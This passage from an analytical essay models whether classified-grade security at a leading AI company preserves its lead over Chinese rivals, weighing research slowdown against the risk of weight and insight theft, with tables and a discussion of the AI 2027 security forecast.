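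The same scores can give different gaps in months, depending on the calculation. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with eight points on the index, but at Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year, eight points take about seven months. The answers can differ because new models raise the best score in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until a new one scores 158. An open-weight model that scores 151 a month later is seven points behind, but a closed model first beat that score only one month earlier.

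The gap also changes with release dates. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but only ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep in-house. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer than these comparisons show.

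Six months is therefore a reasonable working figure, but four or nine would also be defensible. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and finding it harder to train on American models' answers.

### How long a lead lasts

Let *L* be the lead today and *c* the transition cost, both in months, and let *s* be the slowdown. Suppose the leader and the follower would advance at the same speed without the new security. After *T* months under it:

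Lead = *L* − *c* − *sT*

With a 22 percent slowdown, for example, the leader makes 0.78 months of progress each month, so the follower gains 0.22 months. The follower catches up after (*L* − *c*) ÷ *s* months. The table shows the result for a six-month lead.

| Slowdown | Lead gone after, with no transition cost | Lead gone after, with a 3-month transition cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 60 months | 30 months |
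| 22 percent | 27 months | 14 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 6 months |

The lead would run out sooner if the follower was already catching up. Clark reports that UK AISI found open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, but by only 4 to 7 months in its 2026 tests. If a six-month lead was already shrinking by two months a year, a 10 percent slowdown would use it up in about 23 months instead of 60. But that rate may be too pessimistic if Chinese companies are now losing access to chips.

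### From lost productivity to slower progress

If researchers get 40 percent less done, the company's progress may slow by less than 40 percent, because progress also depends on computing power. Stein-Perlman guesses in AI Lab Watch that if AI made a company's employees ten times faster, its overall progress would be only about three times faster.

If progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to a fixed power, that power must be about 0.48, because 10 to the power of 0.48 is about 3. A 40 percent productivity loss leaves 60 percent, and 0.6 to the power of 0.48 is about 0.78, so progress slows by about 22 percent.

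| Loss of staff productivity | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent |
| 40 percent | 22 percent |
| 77 percent | 50 percent |

The same rule converts the 9 to 43 percent loss implied by COCOMO, the software cost model, into a slowdown of about 4 to 24 percent. A six-month lead would then last about 2 to 11 years if the transition itself caused no delay.

This exponent is weak evidence because it comes from a guess in a footnote. Stein-Perlman was also estimating what happens when staff become much faster, and slowing them down could have a larger effect. If researchers can't prepare enough good experiments to keep the chips busy, extra computing power does little to make up for their lost time. In the extreme case where staff are the only limit, a 40 percent productivity loss also slows progress by 40 percent and uses up a six-month lead in 15 months.

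### Losing computing power or AI research agents

Security can also reduce a project's computing power, for example by limiting a training run to one site or requiring chips that are in short supply. If doubling both staff productivity and computing power doubles progress, the exponent for computing power is 0.52, close to the square-root rule in Gan's model of competing AI companies. A hardened project that loses a fifth of its computing power then slows by 11 percent. If its staff are also 40 percent less productive, the total slowdown is 30 percent and a six-month lead lasts 20 months.

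AI research agents could have a much larger effect. Suppose the leader and the follower both adopt agents that triple their rate of progress. A six-month lead then shrinks to two months, even if security slows nobody, because the follower can do in two months what used to take six. The table shows how long a two-month lead lasts under different restrictions on the leader.

| Effect of security on the leader | Slowdown | Lead gone after |
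|---|---|---|
| Overall staff productivity falls by 40 percent, agents included | 22 percent | 9 months |
| Agents make staff five times faster instead of ten | 28 percent | 7 months |
| The leader can't use agents at all | 67 percent | 3 months |

A three-month transition would be longer than this entire lead. A project that expects agents to speed up its research therefore has good reason to switch to strict security before that happens.

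Automation may also reduce how much security slows research. If agents do nine-tenths of the research work and security slows only the tenth done by humans by 40 percent, total productivity falls by 4 percent and progress slows by about 2 percent. This holds only if the agents don't have to wait for people to approve each experiment.

If the leader has such agents and the follower doesn't, the leader can slow down much more without losing its lead. Even with a 22 percent slowdown, a leader working at triple speed advances more than twice as fast as the follower. But theft would also do the most damage in this case, because the follower could use the stolen agents to speed up its own research. Stein-Perlman argues in AI Lab Watch that if such systems can be stolen immediately, the company that built them can't give safety much priority without being overtaken.

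### Adding the risk of theft

Let *p* be the chance that a thief succeeds within *T* months without the stricter security, and *R* the lead that remains after a theft. On average, theft costs the leader *p*(*L* − *R*) months. If the security stops all theft, it costs the leader *c* + *sT* months. Security therefore preserves more of the lead on average when:

*p*(*L* − *R*) > *c* + *sT*

Suppose a theft would cut a six-month lead to one month and has a 60 percent chance of happening within a year. The expected loss is 0.6 × 5 months, or three months. The table compares this with the loss from security over the same year, including one month lost to the transition.

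| Case | Lost to security | Expected loss to theft | Preserves more of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent slowdown | 2.2 months | 3 months | Stricter security |
| 22 percent slowdown | 3.6 months | 3 months | No stricter security |
| 22 percent slowdown, but secrecy also slows the follower by 10 percent | 2.4 months | 3 months | Stricter security |

In the last case, the follower loses 1.2 months over the year because it can no longer learn from the leader's work. Past cases of secrecy don't show reliably whether a rival would lose that much. Rivals can also learn in ways that laboratory secrecy doesn't block. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through distillation, The Korea Times reported. A company can make distillation harder without putting its researchers behind an air gap, so defenses against distillation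 may extend a lead while slowing research less than classified-grade security would.

A longer lead justifies stricter security because a thief can take more of it, while a given slowdown loses the same number of months. In this example, security preserves more of a six-month lead if it slows research by less than about 17 percent. The limit is 7 percent for a four-month lead and 32 percent for a nine-month lead.

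A 60 percent chance of theft in one year may be too high. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI-race scenario AI 2027, includes a poll of 27 people at a 2024 workshop on AI security. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. If "most likely" means a 50 percent chance spread evenly over those five years, the chance is about 13 percent a year. The expected loss from theft in the example would then be less than the month lost to the transition, so the security would not preserve more of the lead even if it caused no further slowdown.

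However, the risk of theft probably rises as models become more valuable, and the poll did not cover stolen insights. Security preserves more of the lead if the chance of theft in that year is above 44 percent with a 10 percent slowdown, or above 73 percent with a 22 percent slowdown.

A longer race increases the losses from both the slowdown and theft, but in different ways. The table assumes a 10 percent slowdown and spreads the 60 percent yearly chance of theft evenly over time.

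| Length of race | Expected loss to theft | Lost to security |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 1 year | 3.0 months | 2.2 months |
| 2 years | 4.2 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 years | 4.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 4 years | 4.9 months | 5.8 months |

In a very short race, the leader would lose more time moving to classified-grade security than it would lose to the theft this might prevent. In a long race, the slowdown keeps adding up, while theft can erase at most five months of the six-month lead. This favors preparing the security early but switching it on only for the period when theft would matter most, if the leader can recognize that period in time.

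### Security that sometimes fails

The formula holds only if security stops every theft, which even SL5 might not do. With a 10 percent slowdown, the leader in the one-year example still has a lead of 3.8 months if there is no theft, but only one month if there is. Without the stricter security, its expected lead is three months. The stricter security therefore has to cut the chance of theft from 60 percent to below about 29 percent to increase the expected lead.

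Spies inside the project could make that difficult. Dean starts by assuming that 0.5 percent of the staff who know the main secrets leak them to a rival, which he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would almost certainly include at least one spy, and a group of 100 would have a 39 percent chance of including one. Better screening could lower these figures. One spy might also reveal only part of the lead, especially in a compartmentalized project.

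Security that often fails can leave the leader worse off than before, because the leader loses time to the slowdown and then loses the model as well. A project that tightens security only after a theft also suffers both losses, since the theft cuts its lead and the new security then slows its research. If it has one month of lead left and slows by 22 percent, the follower catches up in less than five months.

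### Stolen weights and repeated theft

A thief who takes only a model's weights may gain less than the formula implies. Suppose the follower steals a model one month behind the leader's best but learns nothing from it that helps its own research. The leader keeps improving while the stolen model stays the same, so the lead grows by a month each month. After five months, the follower's own research has produced a model as good as the stolen one, and the lead is back to six months.

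Such a follower would have to steal repeatedly to stay close. If it stole the newest model every three months, the lead would grow from one month just after each theft to four months just before the next, and average two and a half. A defense that stopped only some of these thefts would still help, because the lead could recover between the successful ones.

Stolen insights would do more lasting damage, as would stolen weights if the model was good enough to do research. The assumption that a single theft permanently cuts the lead to one month fits these cases best.

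### A thief with too few chips

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back most, and that its large electricity supply can't make up for it. A follower short of chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model and would take longer to train the next one.

If the shortage meant that a theft left the leader three months ahead instead of one, the expected loss from theft in the one-year example would fall from 3 months to 1.8. Even a 10 percent slowdown, which shortens the lead by 2.2 months including the transition, would then lose more time than the security saved.

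But the chip shortage makes some stolen insights more valuable. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model helps the thief as much as doubling its chips would. American export controls may therefore weaken the case for strict security around weights but strengthen it for insights about efficiency, even though guarding those insights disrupts research more.

### How much lead is enough

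Comparing average leads treats every month as equally valuable, but a company might need a minimum lead, for example to finish testing a dangerous model before a rival releases one. Without stricter security, the company in the one-year example has a 40 percent chance of keeping all six months of its lead and a 60 percent chance of keeping only one. With perfect security and a 22 percent slowdown, it is certain to keep 2.4 months.

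If the leader needs two months for testing, the security is clearly better, even though the average lead is shorter. If it needs four months, a lead of 2.4 months is too short, and even a 10 percent slowdown would leave only 3.8 months. The leader would then do better to go without the security and accept the risk of theft, because that gives it a 40 percent chance of having enough time.

Nobody seems to know how large a lead is enough for a whole country either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down for safety, since slowing down further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks their implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, they may never consider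 the lead large enough to slow down.

Theft can also do harm outside the race. A thief could use a stolen model for cyberattacks or pass it on to criminals, and the company could not take it back. If the leader considers this harm as bad as losing three more months, the expected loss from theft in the one-year example rises from 3 months to 4.8, which is enough to justify even the 22 percent slowdown. People who agree about the slowdown and the chance of theft can therefore still disagree about whether the security is worth it, because they weigh this other harm differently.

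### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's AI 2027 security forecast, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which China stays about six months behind the leading American company until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the company's best model. The US government then helps the company strengthen its security, and moving from level 3 to level 5 security for weights takes about 12 months.

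The table shows the company's staff with access to important recent secrets, and how many times faster than normal each side's AI research progresses.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American staff with access | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Spies or coerced staff among them | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| American research speed | 2 times | 5 times | 25 times | 1,000 times |
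| Chinese research speed | 1.5 times | 4 times | 10 times | 200 times |

The forecast does not estimate how much security itself slows research. Its slowdowns of 40 percent for China and 5 percent for the United States by the end of 2027 are the effects of each country's cyberattacks on the other. The scenario's main text describes one security measure, closing the fastest internet connections out of the data centers, as slowing progress relatively little, but gives no figure.

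If Dean's research speeds leave out the burden of security, a slowdown of more than 20 percent in April 2027, soon after the theft, would make the American company's research slower than China's. That threshold rises to 60 percent by August and 80 percent by December. The months just after the theft are therefore the worst time to impose heavy security rules, but that is when the company in the scenario starts imposing them.

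Cutting access from 2,000 people to 100 is tolerable in the scenario only because AI does most of the research by then. If people still did all the work and those without access contributed nothing, losing 95 percent of the staff would slow progress by about 76 percent under the 0.48 exponent. Projects without highly capable research agents would probably lose much of their speed if they cut access this far.

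The 12-month transition is also uncertain. In the 2024 workshop poll, 15 of the 27 participants doubted that a whole AI development effort could reach SL5 in under six months, even with a government budget of more than $100 billion. Dean based several estimates on a poll of only about ten people. They gave a 47 percent chance that the government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and he raised that estimate because the scenario assumes closer government attention. If the theft went unnoticed for longer, the company would start tightening security later and the thief might take the next model too.

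Security also protects against sabotage, a benefit that a comparison of theft and delay leaves out. On Dean's sabotage figures, if cyberattacks would slow an unprotected project by 40 percent, security that prevents them but slows research by 22 percent makes the project about 30 percent faster than it would be without protection. In the scenario, China isolates its networks and divides its researchers' knowledge mainly because it fears American sabotage, and Dean thinks its project survives the attacks only because of these measures.
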